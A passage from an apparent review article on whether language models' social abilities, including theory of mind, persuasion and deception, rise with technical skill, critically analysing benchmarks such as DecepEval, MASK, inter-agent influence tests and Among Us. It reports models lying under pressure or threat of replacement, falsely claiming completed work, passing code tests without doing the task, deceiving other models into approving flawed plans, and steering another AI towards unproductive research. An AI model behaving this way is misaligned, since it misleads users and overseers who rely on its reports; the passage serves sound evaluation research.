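Kim and colleagues published results in 2025 for several benchmarks, including FANToM, which uses conversations that people join and leave, so that each person knows different things. In its strictest scoring, a model must answer every question about a conversation correctly. The reasoning model o1-preview did this 44% of the time and GPT-4o 11%. The difference in understanding may be smaller than the gap in scores, because a moderate gain in reliability on each question can produce a fourfold gain in score. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all k questions right with probability pᵏ. With eight questions, a model that is right 76% of the time would get them all right 11% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time would do so 43% of the time.

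Another benchmark in the same data mixes false-belief questions with ones where the character's belief is true. When o3-mini, a small reasoning model, used more effort, its score on false beliefs rose from 62.5% to 99.5%, but its score on true beliefs fell from 65.5% to 28.5%, so the average stayed at 64%. The model seems to have become more likely to answer that the character was mistaken. On a test with only false-belief questions, this would have looked like a large improvement in theory of mind. The larger o1 didn't show this trade-off as its effort increased.

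A month later, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported that reasoning models generally do not outperform similar models without reasoning. The paper compared nine models on three multiple-choice tests. HiToM has stories with deceptive characters and beliefs up to the fourth order, ToMATO asks about the mental states of people in a conversation, and ToMBench covers emotions, desires, intentions and beliefs. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower each reasoning model scored than its counterpart without reasoning. Each Qwen3 model can run with reasoning on or off.

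| Comparison | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini against GPT-4o | −6.0 | −3.0 | +0.6 |
| o3 against GPT-4o | +14.0 | −0.5 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | −14.5 | −3.3 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, on against off | −7.7 | −5.7 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, on against off | +9.4 | −1.8 | +2.1 |
| Average | −1.0 | −2.9 | +2.8 |

Across all 15 comparisons, the average difference is −0.3 points. More reasoning sometimes lowered scores. On HiToM, o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. When the researchers made Qwen3-8B stop reasoning after 1,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. A little reasoning helped models that normally do none. For example, asking DeepSeek-V3 to think step by step raised its score from 66.5% to 72.3%.

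### Why the two studies differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the format of the questions. Gong and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often started from the answer options and looked for reasons to justify one, so they removed the options from HiToM. Turning reasoning on lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 56% to 48% with the options, but raised it from 51% to 63% without them. The altered stories in the January study also had no answer options, so under the most similar conditions both studies found that reasoning helps.

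A limit on response length may account for more of it. Gong and colleagues capped responses at 2,048 tokens wherever they could adjust the setting, which is very roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster in that range. Some of these responses may have been cut off before reaching an answer, which would also explain why shortening the reasoning helped so much. Gong and colleagues instead think that long deliberation about ambiguous situations amplifies noise and overwrites good first guesses. Their data can't distinguish the two explanations without a count of unfinished responses. On ToMATO, wrong answers were less concentrated among the long responses, so the cap is a less likely explanation for the small losses there.

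The studies also measure different things. The January study mainly tests whether a model still answers correctly when the wording is designed to mislead it or when it has to answer several questions in a row. The February study measures average accuracy on standard questions. Reasoning could help a good deal under the January study's conditions while hardly improving average accuracy on standard questions.

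The two studies do not show a social gain to match the technical one. DeepSeek-R1 is clearly better than DeepSeek-V3 at mathematics and code, yet its average over the three February tests is 4.7 points lower. The possible cut-offs make this weak evidence that theory of mind got worse, but the scores don't show a large improvement either. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) likewise describe the evidence on reasoning and social behaviour as scarce and mixed. Van Duijn is also an author of the more optimistic January study.

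### Creating a belief by acting

In a false-belief test, the model only observes. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, asked models to create the false belief. A typical goal is for Olivia to believe that a laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. The model can't tell her anything. It has to send Olivia and the laptop to the break room so that she sees the laptop there, then send her to the cafeteria and move the laptop to reception after she leaves.

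Six models attempted 600 such tasks, 440 of which involved a false belief. Some combined two or three goals, and some concerned what one character thinks another believes. For each task, the researchers wrote a matching set of ordinary questions about a story with the same outcome, and a model passed only if it answered the whole set correctly. These are the results for the false-belief tasks.

| | Passed by answering questions | Passed by acting |
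|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |
| Human participants | – | 55% |

Both skills improved greatly between the small Claude models of 2024 and the leading models of 2025, as all three hypotheses about social and technical skill predict. Among the four newer models, though, the question scores are close together and barely predict how well each model acts. GPT-5 has the lowest question score of the four and by far the highest acting score.

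The same pattern holds for individual tasks. GPT-5 passed 338 of the 440 tasks by answering and 350 by acting. If the two results were independent, it should have passed both versions of about 269 tasks (338 × 350 / 440). It passed both versions of 276. Knowing that GPT-5 could answer the questions about a situation therefore helped very little in predicting whether it could create that situation.

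GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are also nearly level on SWE-bench Verified but 32 points apart on the task of creating false beliefs. This gap may not be purely social, because GPT-5 scores higher on Epoch AI's general index and the task also requires keeping track of several rooms and carrying out steps in the right order. A model could understand the other person perfectly and still fail because it lost track of an object.

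Planning explains only part of the difficulty. Goals that involved only true beliefs also took planning but didn't require hiding anything, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of achieving them by acting were about six times as high as for goals that involved false beliefs. Slater and colleagues see this as a good sign for safety, since it suggests that models are better at informing than at misleading. But people also did worse on false beliefs, so the gap probably reflects the difficulty of the task more than any reluctance to deceive. The gap was also much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model in the study.

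The human score is a rough benchmark. The 40 participants were online workers who had passed two practice tasks, and a motivated expert might do much better. The participants also moved characters around on a screen, whereas the models worked in text. The characters go wherever the model sends them without questioning it, so they are much easier to fool than real people.

### Social Arena

Van Duijn and colleagues describe a "knowing-doing gap" across many social tasks. For example, a model may correctly predict an opponent's next move in a game but fail to adjust its own in response. The largest recent test of social skill is partly an attempt to measure this gap in everyday situations.

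*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models play characters in 5,702 invented scenes. In one, former colleagues Alex and Jamie meet in a café. Alex's company has just raised money, while Jamie is stuck in a department that keeps losing staff. Jamie mentions working three weekends in a row and answering emails at two in the morning. Playing Alex, the model first writes out the character's thoughts about what both people feel, want and know, then replies in one to three sentences.

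Trained annotators compared the responses of two unnamed models and chose the better one, or marked both as good or both as poor. At least three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The 17,676 votes were part of a project that spent $132,400 on recruiting and training annotators. The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If two models have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first should win a share of

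1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

of their contests, so a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%.

GPT-5.1, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8 ranked highest, with similar ratings. Models with openly available weights ranked in the middle, except for small ones (Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-20b and OLMo 3.1 32B), which ranked lowest. Rankings also varied by type of scene. A model that handled conflicts well was not reliably good with friends or romantic partners, so even this one form of social skill does not behave like a single ability.

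Alibaba's Qwen3-235B wrote and filtered the scenes, which may have given the closely related Qwen3-Max an advantage. Most of the researchers also work at Alibaba, but favouritism is less likely, because the annotators did not know which model they were judging and another Alibaba model, Qwen3.5, did poorly.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models understand social situations much better than they act in them, but the annotators' written comments don't clearly show this. They sorted the comments into 100 categories and found that six of the ten most common concerned behaviour, such as calming a conflict or getting a problem solved. Chance would produce the same proportion, because 60 of the 100 categories concern behaviour. Comments on how well the models understood other people were also overwhelmingly negative. In addition, the study doesn't separate understanding from behaviour cleanly.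 It counts whether a reply really soothes someone as understanding, although soothing someone is a behaviour. The belief-induction study gives better evidence of a gap, because it tests both understanding and action in the same situation, and each test has a definite right answer.

### "Largely orthogonal"

Wang and colleagues also claim that social intelligence is "largely orthogonal to problem-solving abilities", or nearly unrelated to them. Their evidence is that some models do about equally well on science, coding and agent benchmarks but differ greatly in Social Arena. In the two pairs they name, Qwen3.5 rates well below Qwen3-Max, and GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, rates well below Claude Sonnet 4.5.

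Two pairs of models can't support such a general claim. Fifteen models make 105 pairs, and some will go against the trend even when the overall relationship is strong. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, is the share of pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. At τ = 0.8, which is a close match, the tests would still put about 10% of the pairs (ten or eleven) in opposite orders. The right check is the correlation between the ratings and a technical index across all 15 models, which Wang and colleagues do not report.

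The ranking also counts against the claim. Three small models took the last three places, and if social rating were unrelated to overall capability, those three would do so only once in 455 times. More plausibly, social and technical skill rise together over a wide range of models and diverge among the strong ones, as the shared-base hypothesis predicts. The two pairs fit this reading well, but ordinary differences in how companies train their models to talk could also explain them.

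Each response is also a single turn in a role play, so a model has no chance to detect that a remark went badly and recover, or to build trust. Good first replies may depend mostly on tone, which developers can change fairly easily in post-training. Technical skill might matter more in a long and complicated conversation.

*Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent*, by Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024), makes an earlier version of the same argument. They gave 13 models multiple-choice questions based on Reddit requests for relationship advice, treating the most popular replies as the right answers. GPT-3.5 came first with 55.2% and GPT-4 second with 54.4%, although GPT-4 was far ahead on mathematics. They report that the social scores correlated less with the academic scores than the academic scores did with each other, and conclude that social intelligence is distinct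 from academic intelligence.

For 12 of the models, scores on the social test correlate at about 0.66 with scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This is lower than the correlation of about 0.93 between GSM8K and a set of hard reasoning tasks, but still substantial. With 12 models, the 95% interval around 0.66 runs from about 0.14 to 0.90, so the data are compatible with a weak link or a very strong one.

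The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is also suspect. Xu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write the correct answers and some of the wrong ones, which may have made the questions easier for GPT-3.5. Any such fault lowers the correlation with other tests, even if the underlying skills are closely related.

Many of the wrong answers came from what Xu and colleagues call superficial friendliness. When someone had wronged a character, models recommended tolerance however serious the harm was. Models told to be disagreeable scored higher than models told to be agreeable. Such an instruction can't teach a model anything about people, so part of the deficit came from disposition rather than a lack of understanding. The distinction between ability and willingness therefore matters even in tests that don't involve manipulation.

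### Questions, votes and AI judges

Question tests show whether a model can work out what someone thinks when a researcher asks it directly. They are easy to run, and their scores are easy to compare with mathematics scores. But GPT-5's results show that these tests can't establish whether a model will use such an inference when planning what to do. Familiar question types are also likely to overstate the ability of models that have seen many examples, so unfamiliar wording and a mix of true and false beliefs would improve a test more than another thousand standard questions.

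Human votes can show which of two responses people prefer, even when there is no single right answer. But these preferences reflect values as well as skill. Social Arena instructed annotators to mark down invented facts, compromises that would do harm in the long run and sympathy for wrongdoers, and it excluded scenes involving serious crime, fraud or major betrayal. A very skilled manipulator could lose under these rules, so a high rating shows that a model behaves well in conversation but is much weaker evidence of how well it could exploit someone.

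People also disagree with each other. All three annotators chose the same label for 39% of the comparisons, and exactly two did for another 53%. Two annotators picked at random would therefore agree about 57% of the time, compared with 25% if they guessed among the four labels.

AI judges are much cheaper than human annotators but are poor substitutes for them on this task. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max label 152 comparisons that experts had already judged. The four models agreed with the experts between 43% and 45% of the time, while individual human annotators agreed with them 84% of the time. A ranking based on such a judge mostly reflects that judge's preferences. AI judges can do better on other tests, such as the persuasion test Rationale, so researchers need to check a judge against people on each new test before relying on its scores.

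## Tests of deception

A model that lies more often than another may still be worse at deceiving. Suppose two models each face 100 situations in which a lie would help them. The first lies in 40 of them and fools 12 listeners, a success rate of 30%. The second lies in only 10 and fools 9, a success rate of 90%. A test that counts lies will make the first model look four times as deceptive, although the second is much better at deceiving.

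Most published tests of deception count a model's lies, but that number mostly reflects willingness to deceive. The success rate reflects ability, so it is the better measure of whether deception has improved along with mathematics. Counting lies is easier because researchers only have to compare a model's statements with facts it already had. To measure success, they also need a listener who doesn't know the truth and might believe the lie. Counting also suits a company that is about to release a model and wants to know whether it will mislead users.

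*AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), defines a signal as deceptive if it gives someone a false belief and leads them to act in a way that benefits the sender. A lie that nobody believes would not meet this definition, though most benchmarks count it as deception. The survey attributes deception to incentives from training, the capability to deceive and a trigger in the situation. A change in how often a model lies could come from any of these.

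Early research tested whether models could deceive at all. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Hagendorff in which GPT-4 could carry out deception strategies, while an older GPT-3 model failed even in simple scenarios. GPT-4 was also better at technical tasks, so both abilities improved between generations. The study can't show whether size, training data or training methods caused the gain in deception.

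### How often models deceive

*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent count, using 1,532 pairs of tasks from 28 professional fields. Both tasks in a pair have the same facts and tools, but one also gives the model a reason to deceive: pressure, an incentive, an opportunity or a conflict between goals. In one case, an editor warns that missing a deadline could get the model replaced. The model always has the relevant facts, so a false report is unlikely to be an honest mistake. For example, if a tool shows that a file does not exist, the researchers check whether the model claims to have downloaded it.

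The table shows how often each model deceived when it had a reason to, with the rate for the neutral version in brackets. The long tasks have many steps and introduce new information along the way.

| Model | Tool use | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78% (19%) | 44% (7%) | 99% (51%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% (24%) | 22% (4%) | 99% (22%) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 46% (5%) | 27% (11%) | 85% (6%) |
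| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% (2%) | 32% (2%) | 48% (2%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% (7%) | 28% (13%) | 97% (55%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36% (11%) | 68% (22%) | 79% (53%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% (9%) | 64% (20%) | 83% (58%) |
| Grok 4.5 | 55% (6%) | 40% (5%) | 100% (3%) |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 27% (5%) | 11% (2%) | 94% (33%) |
| Average | 51% (10%) | 37% (10%) | 87% (31%) |

Xu and colleagues then compared these rates with the models' scores on similar technical benchmarks. In tool use, more capable models were generally less likely to deceive when they had a reason to. In coding, they showed a weak tendency to deceive more. On long tasks, so many models had rates close to 100% that capability could hardly make a difference.

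Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 show both trends. Opus 5, the more capable model, deceived about half as often as Haiku in tool use but more than twice as often in coding. The definition of deception may explain part of the increase in coding. Those tasks count a model as deceptive if its code passes the tests without doing what the task asked, and a better programmer has more ways to do that. The coding trend also depends heavily on Opus 5 and its close relative Sonnet 5, which have by far the highest rates of deception in coding.

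Models of similar capability from different developers often deceived at very different rates. GLM-5.3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol have similar scores on the technical benchmark for long tasks, but GLM-5.3 Flash deceived in 94% of the long tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. At similar levels of coding ability, the Claude models deceived more than the GPT models.

The deception rate can also vary greatly within one model. When the number of reasons to deceive rose from one to four, the share of tool-use tasks in which Opus 5 deceived fell from 58.7% to 19.3%, and its refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. Among the tasks it did not refuse, the share in which it deceived also fell, from about 77% to 45%. Its ability was the same, so the change came from willingness, as with refusals in the manipulation tests.

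None of these figures measure how convincing the models were. Claude Fable 5, which judged the results, was given the facts, so a clumsy lie counted the same as a skilful one. It agreed with human annotators on 97 of 100 sampled cases.

### Honesty and accuracy

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. Tests that only check whether answers are true measure knowledge as well as honesty, so a model that learns more facts can look more honest. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured honesty separately. They first gave a model a reason to say something false, such as a request for a press statement that the truth would undermine. Then they asked it about the same fact several times in neutral terms to find out what it believed. They counted the statement as a lie if it contradicted that belief, whether or not the belief was correct.

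Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to have more accurate beliefs (ρ = 0.87) but to be less honest (ρ = −0.60). Lying rates also varied between models of similar age. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, DeepSeek-V3 in 54% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. GPT-4.5 is much more capable overall than the original GPT-4o, but the two lied about equally often, in 43.5% and 44.5% of cases.

The negative correlation doesn't show that larger models are more inclined to lie. Ren and colleagues counted a lie only when a model had a consistent belief, so a model that knows little has fewer chances to be counted as lying. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief on 50% of the questions and a large one on 90%, and each lies on half of those. The small model will lie on 25% of all the questions and the large one on 45%, though they are equally dishonest. Dividing the number of lies by the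 number of questions on which a model has a consistent belief would fix this.

Another weakness of the honesty score is that it measures the share of answers that are not lies, so a model that dodged every question would get a perfect score. No model in the main comparison gave an openly honest answer more than 46% of the time. A post on the forum LessWrong, *smarter models lie less*, criticises the score and recommends also reporting the share of honest answers. It also reaches the opposite conclusion about capable models, that they lie less.

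The choice of questions may also have affected the trend. According to Scale Labs, the research arm of one of the benchmark's makers, the prompt writers tested their prompts on models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, to find ones that got the models to lie. This could make those models look less honest than older, weaker ones. Between 15% and 25% of the prompts in most categories, and about half of those on disinformation, directly asked for a false statement. A model that lies in response to such a prompt is following instructions, which larger models do better.

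Researchers can change a model's honesty without retraining it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes. The method raised Llama 3.3 70B's share of honest answers on MASK from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. This fits Ren and colleagues' view that honesty depends more on design and fine-tuning than on the general capability gained in pre-training.

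By contrast, *AI Deception* claims that developers cannot remove deception without damaging a model's core intelligence. If this means that capable models must lie often, the results from DecepEval and MASK count against it. Neither benchmark measures skill at deceiving, so the results don't show whether developers could remove that skill.

### Whether the lie works

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured whether deception changes another model's decision. In three of their five settings, one model asks another to approve something the second has good reason to reject: a plan that conflicts with data-protection rules, code with a security flaw, or a research report that departs from its registered plan. The second model checks the request against written documents, and the two exchange at most eight messages. In some runs, the researchers instructed the first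 model to persuade, deceive or threaten the second, and in the control runs they gave no such instruction.

The table gives the average increase in approval over the control runs, in percentage points, across 18 pairs of models.

| Instruction | Runs in which the model followed the instruction | All runs |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | +17.7 | +18.9 |
| Deceive | +35.5 | +31.2 |
| Threaten | +15.0 | +5.7 |

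The middle column comes closer to measuring ability, because it leaves out models that refused or did something else. The last column also reflects willingness. The difference is clearest for threats, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to make in 95% of its runs.

These estimates isolate the effect of deception less well than a randomised comparison of lies with honest arguments would. The middle column counts a run as deception only if the model later admitted that its claim was false. Gemini 3.1 Pro always admitted this, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only 18% of the time, so the figure gives more weight to models that admit their false claims more often. A second method, which avoids this selection, puts the effect of deception at about 36 points after a correction. All three effects also partly reflect persistence, because the first model could keep trying after a rejection, while the control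 runs ended at the first decision.

Deception nevertheless had about twice the effect of persuasion. But in the British trials on people, telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. The results probably differ because an approval can depend on a single fact, such as whether a safeguard is in place, while a political opinion seldom does. Persuasion and deception were also hard to separate, since 57% of the persuasion runs contained a false claim even though the researchers had told the models not to make things up.

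Results depended heavily on which models interacted and what they discussed. Deception significantly increased approval in 32 of 53 combinations of models and setting, and significantly reduced it in three. For persuasion, Smith and colleagues found no clear ranking of models because performance varied so much between settings. In a fourth setting, two models negotiated a meeting time. The first model got its preferred slot in 70% of runs with deception, 36% with persuasion, and 3% in the control runs.

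The fifth setting tested only persuasion, with one AI researcher trying to steer another towards an unproductive line of work. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to persuade a copy of itself, the share of runs in which the copy changed direction rose by more than 62 percentage points. GPT-5.4 had little or no detectable effect on its targets.

An average over such results depends as much on the pairs and settings tested as on the deceiver. Smith and colleagues also did not compare their results with technical scores, so the study shows that current models can deceive each other, but not whether this skill has grown along with skill in mathematics or coding.

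### Deceivers and detectors

Social deduction games test both deceiving and detecting deception. In Among Us, most players are crewmates who do chores around a spaceship, while one or two are impostors who secretly try to kill the crewmates. At meetings, the players talk and vote on whom to throw out.

*WOLF* (2025) summarises earlier research in which models lied convincingly but were poor at noticing lies. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, found a similar imbalance across model generations. They had 18 models play 2,054 games, each with five crewmates and two impostors, and gave each model separate chess-style ratings for the two roles. Newer models had higher impostor ratings, and reasoning models did especially well, but there was no such trend in crewmate ratings. This suggests that models had become better at deceiving, but not at detecting deception, as their technical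 skill rose.

Team size may explain part of the difference. An impostor is half of its team and a crewmate only a fifth, so a model's skill affects the result less when it plays as a crewmate. This would bring crewmate ratings closer together and make a real improvement harder to see.

The larger problem is that an impostor can win without fooling anyone. In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) ran 8,718 games of Among Us with 21 models and asked players before and after each meeting how likely each other player was to be an impostor. For crewmates, ratings based on wins had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy at identifying impostors. For impostors, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.22 with success at lowering suspicion and 0.47 with a measure of survival and progress towards their goals. The rise that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found may therefore reflect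 better planning as well as better lying.

The next table gives Mirakhor's averages for games in which each model played against copies of itself. The detection score is 1 minus the average squared error of a crewmate's guesses. The deception score is how much suspicion of an impostor fell during a meeting, so a negative score means suspicion rose.

| Models | Detection | Deception |
|---|---|---|
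| Open, 3–4 billion parameters | 0.797 | −0.050 |
| Open, 8 billion parameters | 0.788 | −0.031 |
| Open, 26–70 billion parameters | 0.831 | −0.099 |
| Commercial, smaller | 0.833 | −0.082 |
| Commercial, larger | 0.839 | −0.096 |

Mirakhor concludes that greater capacity makes models better at detecting deception but not at deceiving, the reverse of the earlier finding. Across the 21 models, detection and deception scores had a correlation of −0.75. But a model that plays against itself faces better detectors as it improves, so its deception score can fall even if it lies more skilfully. Games between different models avoid this problem, and in those games larger open models were still better at detecting deception but no better at deceiving.

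Both scores are hard to interpret. A crewmate who learned nothing and gave every other player the same probability would score about 0.80 for detection, averaged over the four versions of the game. The smallest models did no better than that, and the best model, at 0.857, did only moderately better.

The deception score doesn't account for how suspicion would have changed if the impostor had said nothing. Suspicion of a guilty player tends to rise as the others share what they saw. If it would have risen by 30 points and a lie held the rise to 10, the lie worked, but the impostor still gets a score of −0.10. So although all 21 models had negative scores, some may still have deceived other players.

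Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, designed a game that makes the skills easier to separate. One player is a criminal, one is a detective who knows who the criminal is, and one is a villager who knows nothing. After two rounds of discussion they vote, so the outcome depends mostly on whom the villager believes. If p is the criminal's chance of winning, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

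where m is the criminal's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v is the villager's sensitivity to the difference between them. Suppose the detective is the stronger speaker and m − d is −0.6. With a villager who votes at random (v = 0), the criminal wins 50% of the time. With v = 1 this falls to 35%, and with v = 2 to 23%. Because the formula includes the opponents' skills, it does not penalise a deceiver for facing good detectives.

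In 14,000 games among ten models, larger models had no consistent advantage. Grok 3 Mini was the best villager, voting correctly 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 was the worst at 50.6%, no better than chance and behind two small open models. Yet it had the largest persuasive effect on people in Chen and colleagues' August 2025 survey, so a model can evidently be good at persuading others and bad at judging whom to believe.

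The rules may have contributed to this result. Players had to begin their answer with the name of the person they were voting for, before explaining why, which puts a model at a disadvantage if it doesn't reason before answering. A high v is also not quite the same as skill at spotting lies, because a more sensitive villager is fooled more often if the criminal argues better than the detective.

Another way to compare deceivers is to test them all against the same detector. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, had GPT-4 Turbo read transcripts of the party game Mafia, without knowing the roles, and guess who the criminals were. Less accurate guesses indicated better deception. They ran the same test on games between people as a human baseline.

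This method depends on a good detector. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five AI judges could identify the hidden wolves in Werewolf, a similar game, from what the players said. The judges were right 61% to 70% of the time. A detector this weak might miss real differences between skilled deceivers, and one that improves with each generation would make progress in lying look smaller than it is.

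People would be the most relevant detectors of deception, but *RogueAI* (2026) notes that social deduction tests typically have models lie to other models. To measure whether models are getting better at deceiving people, a study would have to change the model while keeping the human players and the rules the same, as the persuasion trials do.

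## Whether benchmark scores show a separate social dimension

Most of the experiments so far tested one or two social skills on a small group of models. Researchers can also take many models' scores on many tests and work out how many separate abilities it takes to explain the differences between models. If social skill is distinct from technical skill, scores on social tests should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on mathematics and coding tests.

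### How to count dimensions

These invented scores for five models on four tests show how the method works.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Persuasion | Negotiation | Average of all four | Technical average minus social average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27 | 23 | 37 | 33 | 30 | −10 |
| B | 49 | 51 | 29 | 31 | 40 | +20 |
| C | 48 | 52 | 48 | 52 | 50 | 0 |
| D | 49 | 51 | 69 | 71 | 60 | −20 |
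| E | 77 | 73 | 67 | 63 | 70 | +10 |

Scores on every pair of tests are positively correlated. The correlation is 0.98 between mathematics and coding, 0.98 between persuasion and negotiation, and about 0.6 between a technical test and a social one.

Principal component analysis rescales the tests to have the same spread, then finds the weighted sum of them that varies most from model to model. Here that sum weights all four tests equally, so it amounts to the average in the table, and it accounts for 79% of the variation in the scores. The next component is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the average. Here it is the technical tests minus the social ones, and it accounts for another 20%. Two numbers per model, its average and the difference between its technical and social scores, therefore reproduce the twenty scores almost exactly.

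Researchers express the size of a component as an eigenvalue, λ, which measures variance in units of one test. With K tests, a component's share of the variance is λ / K. The overall level has an eigenvalue of 3.16 and the lean has 0.79. A common rule is to keep only components with eigenvalues above 1, which would discard the lean even though these scores were designed to contain it. A stricter check, called parallel analysis, shuffles each column many times to break any connection between the tests, then keeps only the components larger than nearly all of those in the shuffled tables. With just five models, the lean would fail that check too.

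Factor analysis, a related method, assumes that a few unobserved abilities cause scores on different tests to correlate, and it separates out the variation specific to each test. A test's loading measures how strongly it is related to a factor, and the squared loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor explains. Many studies use the first principal component as a proxy for the general factor.

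Both methods can only find dimensions that the tests measure. Without the persuasion and negotiation columns, the first component in the invented table would account for 99% of the variation and the social dimension would disappear, even though the models are the same. Including one social test hardly helps. Suppose nine technical tests correlate at 0.98 with each other and at 0.6 with a single persuasion test. The first component then explains 92% of the variance and the second only 6%, which a researcher would probably dismiss as noise.

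### Evidence for a single dimension

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, with an average of 0.73. A general factor explained 65.6% of the variance (its squared loadings summed to 7.87 across the 12 tests). A set of mathematics questions had the highest loading on this factor, at 0.96. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower abilities beneath the general factor but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

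The sample is less varied than its size suggests. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a public repository, and removed those that looked like near-copies. Many of the remaining 591 are probably still adaptations of the same few base models.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports an even stronger factor in newer data, which explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten current benchmarks. Loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions from many disciplines, to 0.94 for the science test GPQA Diamond.

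Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, then compared how the benchmarks ranked models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. A model's rank on a coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics benchmark nearly as well as its rank on another mathematics benchmark would.

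These figures all pool older and newer models, which raises correlations even between unrelated skills. Krakauer (2026) measured this effect in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. He fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only how far each model scored above or below the line for its release date. He also analysed models from two short periods separately. The five benchmarks cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, coding and science.

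| Models | Number | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| All, original scores | 19 | 90% |
| All, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 only | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 only | 7 | 77% |

Steady progress therefore explains only a small part of the agreement. Among models released at about the same time, those that were better at mathematics also tended to be better at science and coding. This is good evidence that technical skills are not fully independent of each other, but it is not evidence about social skills.

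Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since early 2024 as companies began to specialise. On a set of four benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% to 80%, and then to 64% for models released after September 2024. This evidence is weak because the last figure comes from four models, too few for parallel analysis, and scores on several of the older benchmarks were close to the maximum by then. When all the models score about 90%, measurement error makes up more of the difference between them, so the first component's share falls even if their abilities are as closely linked as before.

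He then removed the general component and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. He concludes that models gain in one skill at the expense of another, but the calculation produces negative correlations whatever the models are like. The first component weights the five tests nearly equally, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one test must be below it on another. With K tests of similar spread, the average correlation will be about −1 / (K − 1), or −0.25 for five tests. The result is therefore not evidence that developers have to give up one skill to improve another.

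Model size could inflate the general factor in the same way as release date. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the dominant factor in these studies is largely a proxy for size. When Kearns used a statistical model in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, the dominant factor disappeared. The link is looser in Ilić and Gignac's data, where the general factor has a correlation of 0.54 with the number of parameters. A linear relationship with size therefore explains only about 29% of the variation in the factor between models. Even a perfect correlation with size would be compatible with a single ability, because larger models might have more of it.

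### Evidence for several dimensions

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models, the oldest from 2020, on 27 tasks and found three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Together they explained 82% of the variance. Comprehension and reasoning were moderately correlated (0.51), while reasoning and language modelling were only weakly correlated (0.22).

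Training models to follow instructions may have caused part of this split. Models with this training scored higher on reasoning and lower on language modelling. The lower score makes sense because the training moves a model away from plain text prediction. However, the three-factor model fitted the data rather poorly, and few later studies have tested text prediction.

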